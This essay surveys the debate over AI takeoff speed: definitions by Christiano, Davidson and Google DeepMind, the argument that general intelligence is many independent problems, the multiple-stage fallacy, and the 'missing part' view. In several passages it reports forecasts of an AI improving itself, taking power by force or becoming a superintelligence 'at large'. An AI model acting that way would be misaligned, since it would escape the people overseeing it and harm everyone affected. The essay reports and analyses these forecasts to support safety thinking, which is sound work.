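# Takeoff speed and whether general intelligence is many hard problems or one

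## What a sudden arrival of general intelligence would mean

*Takeoff* is the transition from AI that does a modest share of human intellectual work to AI that does all of it or far exceeds it. Forecasters disagree about how long this transition will last and whether it will include a sudden leap, and much of the disagreement is about whether general intelligence is many problems or one. If a machine needs separate solutions for abilities such as long-term memory, planning and learning from a few examples, and no solution makes the next one easier, then the solutions will probably arrive years apart and general intelligence will emerge gradually. If one technique could supply several of those abilities at once, or if the pieces are of little use until the last one is in place, then AI could go from modest usefulness to full generality in something like a single step. Neither inference is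 certain, because enough researchers working in parallel can solve many separate problems in a short time, and progress on a single problem can be slow.

General intelligence here means the ability to do all, or nearly all, of the intellectual work that people do. A machine with this ability is usually called AGI, for artificial general intelligence, but definitions differ on how capable it must be. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, sets out a plan for systems that match or exceed the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Tom Davidson, in a 2023 study for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, counts a system or a collection of systems as AGI once it can do virtually every cognitive task that a human professional can. These tasks include the thinking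 involved in physical jobs, such as a plumber's diagnosis of a leak, but not the physical work itself.

Current AI comes almost entirely from machine learning. Engineers set up a program with a very large number of adjustable values, and an automatic procedure changes those values until the program's outputs fit a set of examples or earn a good score. This process, called training, takes the place of writing out rules for a task. It uses computing power, or compute, which researchers count in arithmetic operations, and usually a great deal of data. A language model is a program trained to continue a text, which developers then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with a scoring rule. Compute, data and research effort are the *inputs* of AI progress.

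### Four things that go by the name of takeoff speed

In the plainest sense, a *fast takeoff* is one that takes little calendar time, whatever the reason. A shorter takeoff matters because it leaves people less time to notice a danger, argue about it and act. According to a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. Bostrom measures from the arrival of human-level AI. Davidson measures from an earlier point, when AI still falls short of people but already matters a great deal, because he thinks the larger disagreement is about that period.

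A takeoff can be fast without a *jump*, or discontinuity, which is a gain in capability far larger than the previous trend predicts for the inputs added. Suppose AI can do 20 percent of intellectual work, and every tenfold increase in inputs has so far added 10 percentage points. On that trend, reaching 100 percent would take eight more tenfold increases.

| Invented case | Time per tenfold increase in inputs | Course of progress | Time from 20 to 100 percent | Jump? |
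|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady inputs | 2 years | eight steps of 10 points | 16 years | no |
| Exploding inputs | 1 month | eight steps of 10 points | 8 months | no |
| New technique | 2 years | 40 points with no added inputs, then four steps of 10 | 8 years | yes |

When inputs explode, capability rises terrifyingly fast over time, but plotted against inputs it follows the same straight line as in the steady case. The new technique does produce a jump, delivering at once what the old trend would have taken eight years to deliver, yet the takeoff still lasts twelve times as long as in the case of exploding inputs. Whether intelligence is many problems or one bears most directly on the jump. It bears only partly on how long the takeoff lasts, since how fast inputs grow depends on money, chip factories and, perhaps, AI systems doing research themselves.

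AI's capabilities and its economic effects can also grow at different speeds. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes capabilities takeoff (how quickly AI systems improve as they approach and pass human ability) from impact takeoff (how quickly their effect on the world grows). Regulation, safety worries and shortages of physical equipment could keep capable systems out of the economy for decades, so output could rise slowly even if ability rose fast. Impact could also grow faster than capability, if firms adopt strong systems with less delay than they adopted weak ones. In an extreme case, regulation keeps AI out of almost every industry until a system takes power by force, and economic statistics show no effect beforehand.

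Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who expects a very fast takeoff, takes something close to that extreme seriously. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander (2022) reports Yudkowsky's view that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car, since a government has to approve the car. Alexander also gives an illustration in which nothing holds deployment back. An AI's effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 in one year leads to a paper in a third-tier journal, while its rise from 66 to 200 in a later year transforms society. Tripling isn't meaningful on the IQ scale, but the example shows that smooth growth in one quantity can produce an abrupt change in another that people care about more.

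In a fast takeoff, one project could pull far ahead of everyone else, or the whole field could advance together. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a collection of exchanges that began in 2008, is more about this question than about dates. Robin Hanson, an economist, asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that repeatedly uses its tools to improve those same tools, keeps nearly everything to itself, and emerges only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. He doubted that any such company could succeed, because useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community. When the two debated in person in 2011, Yudkowsky framed the question as whether a very small nucleus would control all the resources or a large part of society would share in the change.

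The number of problems affects how far ahead one competitor can get. Among the factors that Hanson lists as widening a lead is how much a product's quality depends on a few crucial choices rather than many small ones. Progress that depends on a few choices is *lumpy*, meaning that a few large advances account for most of the gain. Lumpy progress makes a runaway leader more likely, though rivals can close the gap if they learn of an advance and copy it, and Hanson thought that information had come to leak much more easily over history. Davidson notes that a faster takeoff leaves less time for progress to spread around the world, so fewer actors would matter.

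### The definitions in use

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano defined slow takeoff by growth in world output, which avoids having to define human-level intelligence. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over some full four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before the first two-year doubling. Output that doubles in four years grows about 19 percent a year, and output that doubles in one year grows 100 percent. World output currently grows a little under 3 percent a year, so it takes about 25 years to double.

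Two hypothetical growth paths show how the test works. Suppose growth runs at 10, 15, 25 and 35 percent in successive years. Output more than doubles over those four years, so if it doubles again in the fifth, the takeoff is slow. Suppose instead that growth stays at 3 percent for three years, then reaches 40 percent in the fourth and 100 percent in the fifth. Output rises by only 53 percent over the first four years, so the takeoff is fast. Even the slow path would be far faster than anything on record, since the shortest doubling in the historical series that Davidson uses took 15 years.

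Davidson restates the test as a ratio between one doubling time and the next. He calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow. In his series, the ratios are between 2 and 3 from 1100 to 1913 and below 2 since then. His best guess was a couple of ratios of 3 or 4 followed by a series of ratios slightly under 2, but he gave more than a 20 percent chance to a ratio above 8.

Economic output is an awkward measure for a dispute about capability, partly because economic signs may appear long after dangerous abilities do. The blog post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes another problem. If the part of the economy that AI drives starts tiny and grows smoothly but faster than the rest, it barely affects total output until it is about to overtake everything else, and then the total rises sharply. This takeoff fails Christiano's test for slowness even though technological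 progress was gradual throughout, so a "fast" result on that test is not evidence of a technological jump.

Davidson's main measure, which is closer to what AI systems can do, is the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. He weights each task by its share of total earnings in 2020. AI can "readily" automate a task only if the necessary organisational changes would be profitable and organisations that made them a priority could finish within a year. AI that can perform a task can automate it only if there is also enough computing power to run enough copies to replace everyone doing it.

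Davidson admits his starting point of 20 percent is fairly arbitrary. He thought 5 percent was too low because one or two successes, such as automated driving, could account for it. He rejected 50 percent as too high because AI might already be transforming the world by then. At 20 percent, AI could add roughly $10 trillion a year to a world output of about $100 trillion, half of which goes to labour. His growth model gave a median of about three years for the whole transition, with a tenth of the simulations taking under 0.8 years and a tenth taking over 12.5.

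Shah and colleagues assume *approximate continuity*, meaning that general AI capabilities will grow fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, research effort and data, without large jumps relative to those inputs. The assumption doesn't concern output or how fast capabilities grow in calendar time. If AI systems take over machine learning research and progress explodes, the assumption still holds as long as progress stays in proportion to the extra research effort, most of which machines would then be supplying. Shah and colleagues would count a drastic acceleration relative to the inputs as a jump, which would break the assumption.

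They need the assumption because their approach to safety depends on trial and correction. Developers test a method on the systems they have, find its flaws, and repair them before somewhat stronger systems arrive. If AI went in a single step from present chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, they think it very likely that some major problem would catch the developers unprepared. Perfect smoothness is more than they require, however, and they will accept sudden improvements that meet three conditions:

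- **Not too large.** A model does not go in one leap from complete inability at a task to doing it reliably.
- **Not too frequent.** Surprises are rare enough for developers to deal with the few that come at reasonable expense.
- **Not too general.** A sudden gain stays within a narrow ability, so that the model's other weaknesses still limit what it can accomplish.

These are practical standards with no figures attached, and a developer with little money for safety would have to interpret "too frequent" more strictly than a rich one. The dispute over whether general intelligence is many problems or one bears on the condition on generality. If general intelligence is a long list of separate *subproblems*, meaning distinct abilities or research problems, then solving one of them improves one thing. But if the field lacks only a single *missing part*, a last subproblem whose solution would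 make all the others usable together, then solving it would produce a gain that is both large and general, and two of the three conditions would fail at once.

Approximate continuity also does not guarantee much time. The case of exploding inputs in the table satisfies it fully but leaves only eight months. Shah and colleagues accept this, and expect that people working on safety would need a great deal of help from AI to keep up in such a period.

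### How the dispute developed

In 1959 the British mathematician I. J. Good guessed, in a remark quoted by Shah and colleagues, that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it came near some critical size, in which case the transition would be very short. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) argues from feedback instead. A machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. A person could accept this argument without the earlier guess that the parts are useless until the whole is nearly complete, or accept the guess without the argument. Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed the subject in late 2008 on the blog they then shared. In Alexander's account, Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with many inventors building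 on one another's work over decades, and Yudkowsky expected the transition to take between a few hours and a few years. Yudkowsky returned to Good's paragraph at the opening of a 2013 technical report. In a 2018 essay, Christiano gave a new argument for the gradual view. He argued that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the real thing, so somebody will build it first, and that a slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would already transform the world. He did not consider the matter settled, and Alexander reports that he put the probability of a fast takeoff, as he defined it, at about one third. Christiano and Yudkowsky debated the question online in late 2021. In 2025 Shah and colleagues made approximate continuity one of the five core assumptions behind their approach to safety.

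### Where AI stands in late 2026

Davidson judged in 2023 that AI could readily automate less than 1 percent of cognitive tasks, because estimates put the AI market at $10 billion to $100 billion and automating 1 percent would have been worth about $500 billion a year. The systems of October 2026 are much more capable than those he considered, though no system or collection of systems yet does all human intellectual work. Whether they have crossed his 20 percent line is a matter of judgement because, as he warned, the share of tasks AI can readily automate is hard to measure. An *uneven profile*, or jaggedness, makes the share even harder to measure, because an AI system may exceed experts at some tasks and fail at others that people find easy. Chess programs are an old example of systems that excel at one task and can do nothing else. Shah and colleagues give the best program of 2024 a rating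 of 3643, against 2882 for the strongest human player in history, which implies an expected win rate of 98.8 percent. They also see a trend towards more general systems and no fundamental obstacle that would stop current methods at the human level. In April 2025 they thought it plausible that developers would build powerful AI by 2030.

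## The argument from many independent problems

People who doubt that general intelligence will arrive suddenly often point to how much remains undone. Few of them spell the argument out, but it needs four premises:

1. General intelligence requires solutions to many distinct, hard subproblems.
2. The subproblems are largely *independent*, meaning that solving one does not change the chance of solving another.
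3. General intelligence can arrive suddenly only if researchers solve many of the subproblems at about the same time.
4. So many solutions are unlikely to coincide.

If all four are true, AI will probably acquire the abilities of a general intelligence a few at a time, with years in between.

Different evidence bears on each premise. The human brain is evidence about the number of subproblems, because if one learning procedure produces most human abilities, there may be far fewer subproblems than things people can do. Researchers can test whether the subproblems are independent by checking whether AI systems that improve at one kind of task also improve at others. The premise that general intelligence can arrive suddenly only if many solutions arrive at once depends on how useful an incomplete set of abilities is, and it fails if the field lacks only one part. If the subproblems are independent,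 the improbability of solving many of them at about the same time is mostly a matter of arithmetic, but the calculation requires a rate of progress, which AI systems that do research could change.

### Ten problems at 5 percent a year

Suppose ten subproblems remain, and each has a 5 percent chance of being solved in any given year, whatever happens to the others. The chance that researchers solve none of them in the first year is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent. They have about a 32 percent chance of solving exactly one, about a 7 percent chance of solving exactly two, and about a 1.2 percent chance of solving three or more. The chance that they solve all ten in that year is 0.05 to the tenth power, or about 1 in 10 trillion.

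Clusters of solutions become rarer in later years because fewer problems are left to solve. Over the whole period, the chance that at least one year brings three or more solutions is only about 8 percent.

The waiting times support the gradual view just as strongly. If each problem is solved at a constant rate of 0.05 a year, the first of ten solutions takes 2 years on average. The next takes 2.2 years, because only nine problems remain, and the gaps keep growing until the last, which takes 20 years. The total is 20 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10), or about 59 years. On average, researchers solve half the problems within 13 years and spend the last 20 years with nine of the ten solved, which would leave plenty of time to get used to machines that are nearly general.

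But those decades come entirely from the assumed rate of 5 percent a year. If much more research effort raised the rate tenfold, to 0.5 a year, the last problem would be solved after about 6 years, 2 years after the ninth. The problems would still be independent, and no unusual coincidence would be needed. So even if every premise holds, the argument counts against a jump but not against a takeoff that is short in calendar time.

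The figure of 1 in 10 trillion is also somewhat suspect, because it gives the tenth problem a 5 percent chance even in a year when the other nine have already been solved. Anyone who had watched nine old problems get solved between January and November would conclude that something had changed for the whole field, such as a new technique or a large increase in computing power, and would raise their estimate for the tenth. The figure is correct if the problems are independent, but anyone who gives even a 1 percent chance to a common cause that could solve them all should mostly ignore it.

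### Who makes the argument

Hanson used a version of this argument against the idea that one project could race ahead of the world. Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, quotes his view that a project could not simply become a better learner in general. It would need to excel at "hundreds of specific kinds of learning", which a small team could not easily do. Tomasik also quotes Anders Sandberg, who studies future technologies. Sandberg argues that people have to specialise to keep up as knowledge grows, so a project needs experts in many areas, and a small group cannot get far ahead of everybody else in all of them. He adds that hiring the missing experts would mean the group was no longer small.

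These are good reasons to doubt that a handful of programmers will overtake civilisation, but weaker reasons to doubt that general intelligence will arrive suddenly. A large laboratory can employ specialists in every area it needs, and a whole field can advance quickly.

Hanson's hundreds of items are also closer to separate pieces of knowledge and skill than to research problems. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, written after the two men's debate in 2011, he predicted that the broad abilities of future superintelligences would come mainly from vast mental content and computing resources, with general advances in design adding little, because he thinks powerful general insights are rare. He cites Doug Lenat, who concluded from his work on the program Eurisko that the main obstacle was content, because the more one knows, the faster one can learn. That supports the premise that there are many pieces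 but undermines the premise that they are independent, because if knowledge speeds up learning, each piece makes the next easier to acquire. This does little harm to Hanson's own argument, which is mostly that no single team will gather content faster than all the others combined, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to rule out a rapid rise across the whole field.

Tomasik once leaned towards Yudkowsky's view. In early 2014 a friend pointed out how severely computing power limits any attempt to build a human-level mind, and Tomasik came to think it more likely that society would adapt to AI in small steps, though he does not rule out the alternative. Part of his case for gradual progress would apply even if intelligence were a single problem. He discusses Marcus Hutter's AIXI(tl), a procedure that is in theory an optimal general intelligence but needs an astronomical amount of computation.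 Tomasik argues that even a team with the ideal algorithm would need a lot of hardware or a lot of approximations to make it useful, and that both take time.

The most elaborate recent version is *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) by Bakshi, a lawyer in New Delhi. It lists 23 structural constraints on general intelligence, including causal reasoning, embodiment, the transmission of culture between generations, and symbol grounding (the connection between a system's internal symbols and what they stand for). Bakshi argues that no constraint reduces to any other because they belong to different levels of description, such as computation, biology and institutions, and a law about one level can't be restated in the vocabulary of another. He concludes that no single advance in AI design can produce general intelligence.

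His philosophical argument is not enough to support that conclusion. The argument from many problems requires the abilities to be statistically independent, which doesn't follow from their being conceptually distinct. Two abilities can be different in kind and still improve together. Reading and arithmetic, for example, are distinct skills, and no theory reduces one to the other, yet opening a school in a village that had none will improve both.

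Some of Bakshi's predictions are more relevant. One is that progress in symbol grounding will not carry over to causal reasoning. He would count it as refuted if scores on the two correlated above 0.7 across at least ten families of leading models within the same twelve months. Another is that no single innovation will bring significant gains on three constraints at two or more levels. He warns that correlations between models are hard to interpret, because models share training data and ancestry. Shared data makes it harder for him to tell whether the abilities are the same underneath, but it is relevant to takeoff because data that improves many abilities together would lead to several problems being solved at once.

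### A late date and a sudden arrival

Some of the best-known arguments that cite the number of unsolved problems are about when general intelligence will arrive, not how suddenly. It could arrive in 2100 and still be sudden, if the last necessary piece turns a collection of limited tools into a general worker overnight. It could also arrive by 2032 without any jump, if researchers solved ten problems at a rate of one every six months from 2027 and each solution added its share of the missing ability.

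In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published an essay in *MIT Technology Review* disputing the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction of a "singularity" by 2045, a point at which machines surpass all human abilities. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* outlines their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. Developers could get the software by understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating brains, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought the detailed understanding unlikely by 2045 because it would require a massive acceleration of science.

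They called their reason the complexity brake. In a passage that Kling reproduces in *The Complexity Brake*, they observe that deeper study of a natural system usually requires "more and more specialized knowledge" and ever more complicated theories. They think millions of years of evolution shaped every structure in the brain for a particular job, whereas a chip has billions of identical transistors.

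This makes the problems dependent, because solving one makes the rest harder. In the ten-problem example, if each solution makes the remaining problems 10% less likely to be solved in any given year, the average wait for the last solution rises from 59 years to about 122, and the average gap between the last two solutions rises from 20 years to about 52. This effect would both delay general intelligence and spread its arrival over a longer period.

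Still, Allen and Greaves were arguing about when a singularity would occur. In the extracts in *Existential risk from AI*, they suppose that a singularity of Kurzweil's kind might occur one day and say only that it is a very long way off. The complexity brake also applies most directly to reverse-engineering the brain, which is not how developers built today's AI. Training needs no detailed theory of human cognition, so it is closer to building something from scratch. In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen cited only an essay from 2001 and did not address the arguments of Kurzweil's 2005 book. That is a fair criticism of Allen's scholarship, but it doesn't settle whether understanding gets harder as it deepens.

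*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) gives a more quantitative argument about the date. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, one of whom worked on AI at the drug company GSK and the other at OpenAI, submitted it to a contest run by Open Philanthropy. They estimated how likely it was that by 2043 AI would do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They named ten things that would have to happen, estimated the probability of each given that the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the probabilities.

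| What must happen by 2043 | Estimate | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Industry makes good, cheap robots at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% | 1.1% |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
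| AI does not itself cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The table contains little about the structure of intelligence. One row, at 60 percent, covers all the research needed to find the right algorithms, and only the row on learning speed comes close to describing another subproblem. The other eight rows concern costs, factories and world events. Someone could accept every number in the table and still believe that the algorithms will come from a single breakthrough. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves expected stunning progress in AI over the next twenty years and thought transformative AGI much more likely after 2043.

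### Do long products mislead?

Yudkowsky calls the error he sees in calculations like this one the *multiple-stage fallacy*. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (van Gelder, 2016) describes the example Yudkowsky used. The forecaster Nate Silver had put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at 2 percent, because Trump had to get through six stages with a 50 percent chance at each. Yudkowsky objected that a candidate who has survived five stages has shown he is stronger than people thought, so his chance at the sixth should be well above 50 percent. With invented figures of 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 and 90 percent, the product is 14 percent instead of 2. Trump won the nomination, but that proves little by itself, because events with a 2 percent chance sometimes happen.

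Small errors also compound. The blog post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that slightly low estimates for many steps produce a very low overall probability, even though each estimate looks reasonable. If each of ten steps has a true probability of 90 percent, all ten succeed 35 percent of the time. A cautious forecaster who estimates 80 percent for each gets 11 percent. The same post describes the opposite error, which people can make when they argue that a sudden takeoff is likely because it could happen in many ways. If ten independent routes each have a true chance of 2 percent, the chance of at least one occurring is 18 percent, but a forecaster who estimates 5 percent for each gets 40 percent.

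Christiano had a different objection to the 2043 estimate, that many of its steps were not separate hurdles because a strong result on one can make up for a weak result on another. Better algorithms need fewer chips, and a more capable AI can get useful work out of a clumsier robot. He compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by assuming that each one has to be above average. If the quantities are independent and symmetrically distributed, this gives 1 in 32, when the correct answer is 1 in 2.

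Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated some of this. They concede that a framework which multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and that theirs could be unfair if it ignored alternative paths or if the probability for each step didn't fully assume that the earlier steps had succeeded. They deny making either mistake. They say their steps are generic enough to cover many technical routes. Their 46 percent for chips and power already assumes that a world on its way to AGI builds factories and power plants far faster than the present one does. For risks such as depressions, they count only the cases that would delay AGI past 2043. They put the chance of a severe depression in the period at about 10 percent and assume that half of such depressions would cause that delay, so they subtract 5 percent.

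This answers the charge that they ignored conditional probability, and it partly answers Christiano. For example, their estimate for running costs combines uncertainty about software and hardware, so good luck in one can offset bad luck in the other. But they still give chips and robots separate rows, which leaves out most of the trade-offs there. The result is also very sensitive to the individual estimates. The ten estimates have a geometric mean of about 58 percent, and a mean of 79 percent would give a result of 10 percent, twenty-five times as high. The gap between 58 and 79 percent is a large disagreement about each step, but not an outlandish one on a question this uncertain.

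Multiplying conditional probabilities is still valid, since the rule is a theorem. But each step must be necessary, and the forecaster must estimate its probability assuming the earlier steps have succeeded. Someone who multiplies 5 percent by itself ten times hasn't tried to account for those earlier successes.

### What counts as one problem

These calculations all start from a count, and the counts differ widely. Bakshi began with thirty candidates and reached 23 by merging entries he judged to be the same, such as disagreement and adversarial reasoning. To make his list, a property must be one that any general intelligence would need, not only the human kind. It must also not be covered by another entry, operate at its own level of description, and have support from at least two separate fields of study. He fully examines only six of the 23 and calls the others candidates. Kriuk (2026),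 in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, lists only three properties that any bridge from narrow to general AI must have. A system must cover a wide range of tasks, adapt to new ones without a person retuning it, and change its own structure to suit the problem. In Kriuk's judgement, larger models have done very well on coverage, made partial progress on adaptation and contributed almost nothing on structure.

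The table applies the rate from the worked example to lists of different lengths. The lists count different kinds of things, so the waiting times are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Number of problems | Average wait for the last | Chance that all fall in a given year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (Kriuk's properties) | 37 years | 1 in 8,000 |
| 10 (the worked example) | 59 years | 1 in 10 trillion |
| 23 (Bakshi's constraints) | 75 years | about 1 in 10³⁰ |
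| 300 (one reading of Hanson's "hundreds") | 126 years | about 1 in 10³⁹⁰ |

A list a hundred times longer makes the wait a little over three times as long, while the chance of a coincidence becomes too small to have any practical meaning. A forecaster can make that chance as small as they like by dividing the problems more finely, without any change in the world. Finer division should also raise the rate at which each problem is solved, since part of a problem is easier than the whole, but people who add items to a list rarely make this adjustment. For example, if one problem with an average wait of 20 years is divided into two independent parts, each part must be solved at a rate of 0.075 a year, rather than 0.05, to keep the average wait the same.

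Lists of problems drawn up in advance have gone wrong in two ways, by counting related problems as independent and by treating a separate problem as part of general intelligence. Before programs could turn a written description into a picture, a careful critic might have listed dozens of obstacles, from composition to pleasing combinations of colour. The dialogue *generalization and the multiple stage fallacy* imagines someone arguing that nobody could solve all of those problems in one go, and replies that the problems weren't independent and that image generators exist. The second error occurred with chess. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, recalls that Douglas Hofstadter and others expected winning at chess to require general intelligence. It needed only an efficient search through possible moves.

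A puzzle from Roitblat shows why it is so hard to count the problems in advance. Two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a chessboard, and the task is to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares. A person could try arrangements for a very long time, or could notice that every domino covers one square of each colour and that the missing corners were the same colour, so no arrangement will work. The same observation shows at once that a larger board with those corners missing can't be covered either, whereas trial and error has to start again. Someone who only knew how to try arrangements would count each size of board as a new problem, and would see that they are all one problem only after noticing the colours.

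The number of problems therefore depends partly on the methods people have, and nobody has yet found the methods that matter most here. Some subproblems on a list may remain distinct once they are solved, while others may seem distinct only because people don't yet understand them. The best available check is to test experimentally whether researchers can make progress on one subproblem without progress on the others.

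Roitblat thinks general intelligence will take inventions and discoveries that are very hard to predict, and that today's systems depend on people to do most of the difficult thinking for them. He doesn't conclude that general intelligence is a single problem, but he also holds that there is no quantitative way to tell how close anyone is to it. If he is right, there is no basis for saying that the field is 88 percent of the way there or that ten problems remain. His account of insight also poses a problem for the gradual view. In a puzzle like the chessboard, every answer is wrong until the solver finds the right idea, and no failed attempt brings the solver measurably closer.

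## How partial abilities add up to general ability

According to the argument from many independent problems, general intelligence can arrive suddenly only if researchers solve many of its subproblems at about the same time. This is true if each solution adds its own share of ability, but not if the solutions do almost nothing until all of them are in place. In that case, researchers could solve nine of ten subproblems over several decades with little visible effect, and solving the tenth could produce general intelligence in a single step.

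### Three rules for combining parts

Suppose general intelligence has ten parts, each with a quality between 0 (it doesn't work) and 1 (it works as well as it does in a skilled person). The ability of the whole system then depends on how the ten numbers combine.

Parts are *substitutes* if they can stand in for one another. The ability of the whole is then the average of the ten qualities. Parts are *complements* if each is worth little without the others. In the strict case, the ability of the whole is the lowest of the ten qualities. Another rule for complements multiplies the qualities together, which suits work that is worthless unless every part succeeds.

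| Quality of the ten parts | Sum (divided by ten) | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| nine at 1, one at 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| nine at 1, one at 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| all at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| all at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| all at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| all at 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

When nine of ten parts are solved, a system has 90 percent of full ability if the parts are substitutes and none if they are strict complements. In the ten-problem example, the last solution takes about 59 years on average. Substitutes would give people decades of nearly general machines before then, while with strict complements, full ability would arrive all at once when the last problem was solved.

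The product rule can also produce a fast takeoff when no part is missing. Suppose the failure rate of every part starts at one half and halves each year. The ability of the whole in successive years is then 0.001, 0.06, 0.26, 0.52, 0.73 and 0.85. Most of the rise happens within three years, even though every part improves smoothly.

Once nine parts are at 1, the minimum and the product both equal the quality of the tenth, so general ability improves exactly as fast as that part does. If the last part is long-term memory, and researchers need fifteen years to bring it from useless to excellent, general ability will take fifteen years to arrive too. For general ability to jump, the other nine parts must be ready and the tenth must go from nearly useless to good in one step.

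### The missing part

Hanson's case against a runaway project relies on progress that isn't lumpy. Issa Rice, in the wiki page *Lumpiness*, points out that if AI needs many small insights, progress could still take two courses. Each insight could make the system a little better, which Rice takes to be Hanson's picture. Or most insights could barely help until one carries the system over a threshold, as when someone fits a missing gear to a machine. A jump can therefore happen without anyone making a large discovery. Ben Garfinkel coined the term "sudden emergence", also the title of a page on the same wiki, for this kind of history, in which AI systems remain mostly inconsequential until a jump makes them extremely capable. Whether an explosion of self-improvement follows is a separate question.

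A third page, *Missing gear for intelligence*, contrasts the gear with a "secret sauce", meaning a major conceptual breakthrough. Rice thinks Yudkowsky's writings are ambiguous between the two. In one passage, Yudkowsky says that removing a few simple gears that make up 2 percent of a machine's mass could reduce its performance by far more than 2 percent. The distinction affects how far ahead the winner would be, because rivals might take years to reproduce a major breakthrough, while several laboratories could be within days of the same small fix. Yudkowsky thought that even a seven-day lead could become very large if the leading AI began to improve itself during that week.

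He has also pointed out that evolution can't have built a brain that was useless until one missing part was added, because each of our ancestors had to survive with the brain it had. Engineers can keep a machine that is nine-tenths finished and still useless for as long as somebody pays them. The step from chimpanzee to human is therefore at best a loose analogy for adding a missing part to a machine.

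Nuclear weapons are a closer analogy. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, uses the chain reaction as its example. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, and the outcome depends on how many of those split another atom. If each generation of neutrons is 0.99 times as large as the last, a thousand neutrons will dwindle to practically none over a thousand generations. If it is 1.01 times as large, they will become about 21 million. An engineer can raise the figure from 0.99 to 1.01 by adding slightly more of the same uranium. The bomb's parts were also complements, since enriched uranium was no use as a weapon without a mechanism to bring the pieces together quickly. The first bomb used in war was crude and inefficient, but it was far more powerful than any conventional bomb.

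Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that general intelligence may depend on many factors, each of which has to be good enough. AI might lag in long-term memory or in learning continuously from experience, then seem far more capable once developers fixed the deficit. They don't claim to know which part is missing or how close anyone is to supplying it. A model three or four times larger might be enough, or the field might need a new design and a decade of research. They think a very fast takeoff is fairly likely, but they say their warning about superintelligence doesn't depend on it.

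Eli Tyre, who writes about AI risk, has applied the argument to current systems by describing two possible worlds. In one, researchers already have every technique they need, and larger training runs will supply the remaining abilities. AI might then go from the level of an intern to that of a leading researcher within months, but it would pass through every level in between. In the other, current methods lack some ingredient that somebody eventually finds. The first system to include it would also have the advantages AI already has over people, including breadth of knowledge, working memory and speed. Tyre thinks the world could then go from useful but narrow tools to a superintelligence at large within hours or days. Regulators would also have little to watch, because a researcher's idea is harder to monitor than an enormous data centre.

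Tyre's point is that the finished parts among the ten haven't stopped at 1. Some may have reached 5 or 50 while the missing part stayed near 0. If the missing part then reached human level, the minimum rule would still limit the whole system to that level. Under the product rule, all the surplus in the other parts would count at once. Speed probably behaves more like a factor in a product, because a machine that does a whole job as well as a person, but fifty times faster, completes fifty jobs in the time the person takes for one.

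One reply to Tyre cites the history of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They were arguably the largest publicly known breakthrough of their period, yet progress looked continuous, and OpenAI had a prototype by November 2023, long before it released one. The reply still put the chance that a big algorithmic breakthrough takes AI from well below "very powerful" to that level within a month at about 10 percent. It gave about 40 percent to the milder possibility that very powerful AI emerges while some method less than a year old is making progress substantially faster.

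### Why Google DeepMind expects bottlenecks to prevent jumps

Shah and colleagues use the same two concepts to argue that jumps are unlikely. They expect that when thousands of researchers and billions of dollars a year go into a goal, the work will divide into many streams, each aimed at a subproblem. If the subproblems are complements, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks, so overall progress is small. If they are substitutes, overall progress is the sum of many contributions, so a surprise in one changes the total very little. Researchers also take the easiest gains first, which makes a single decisive insight harder to find later.

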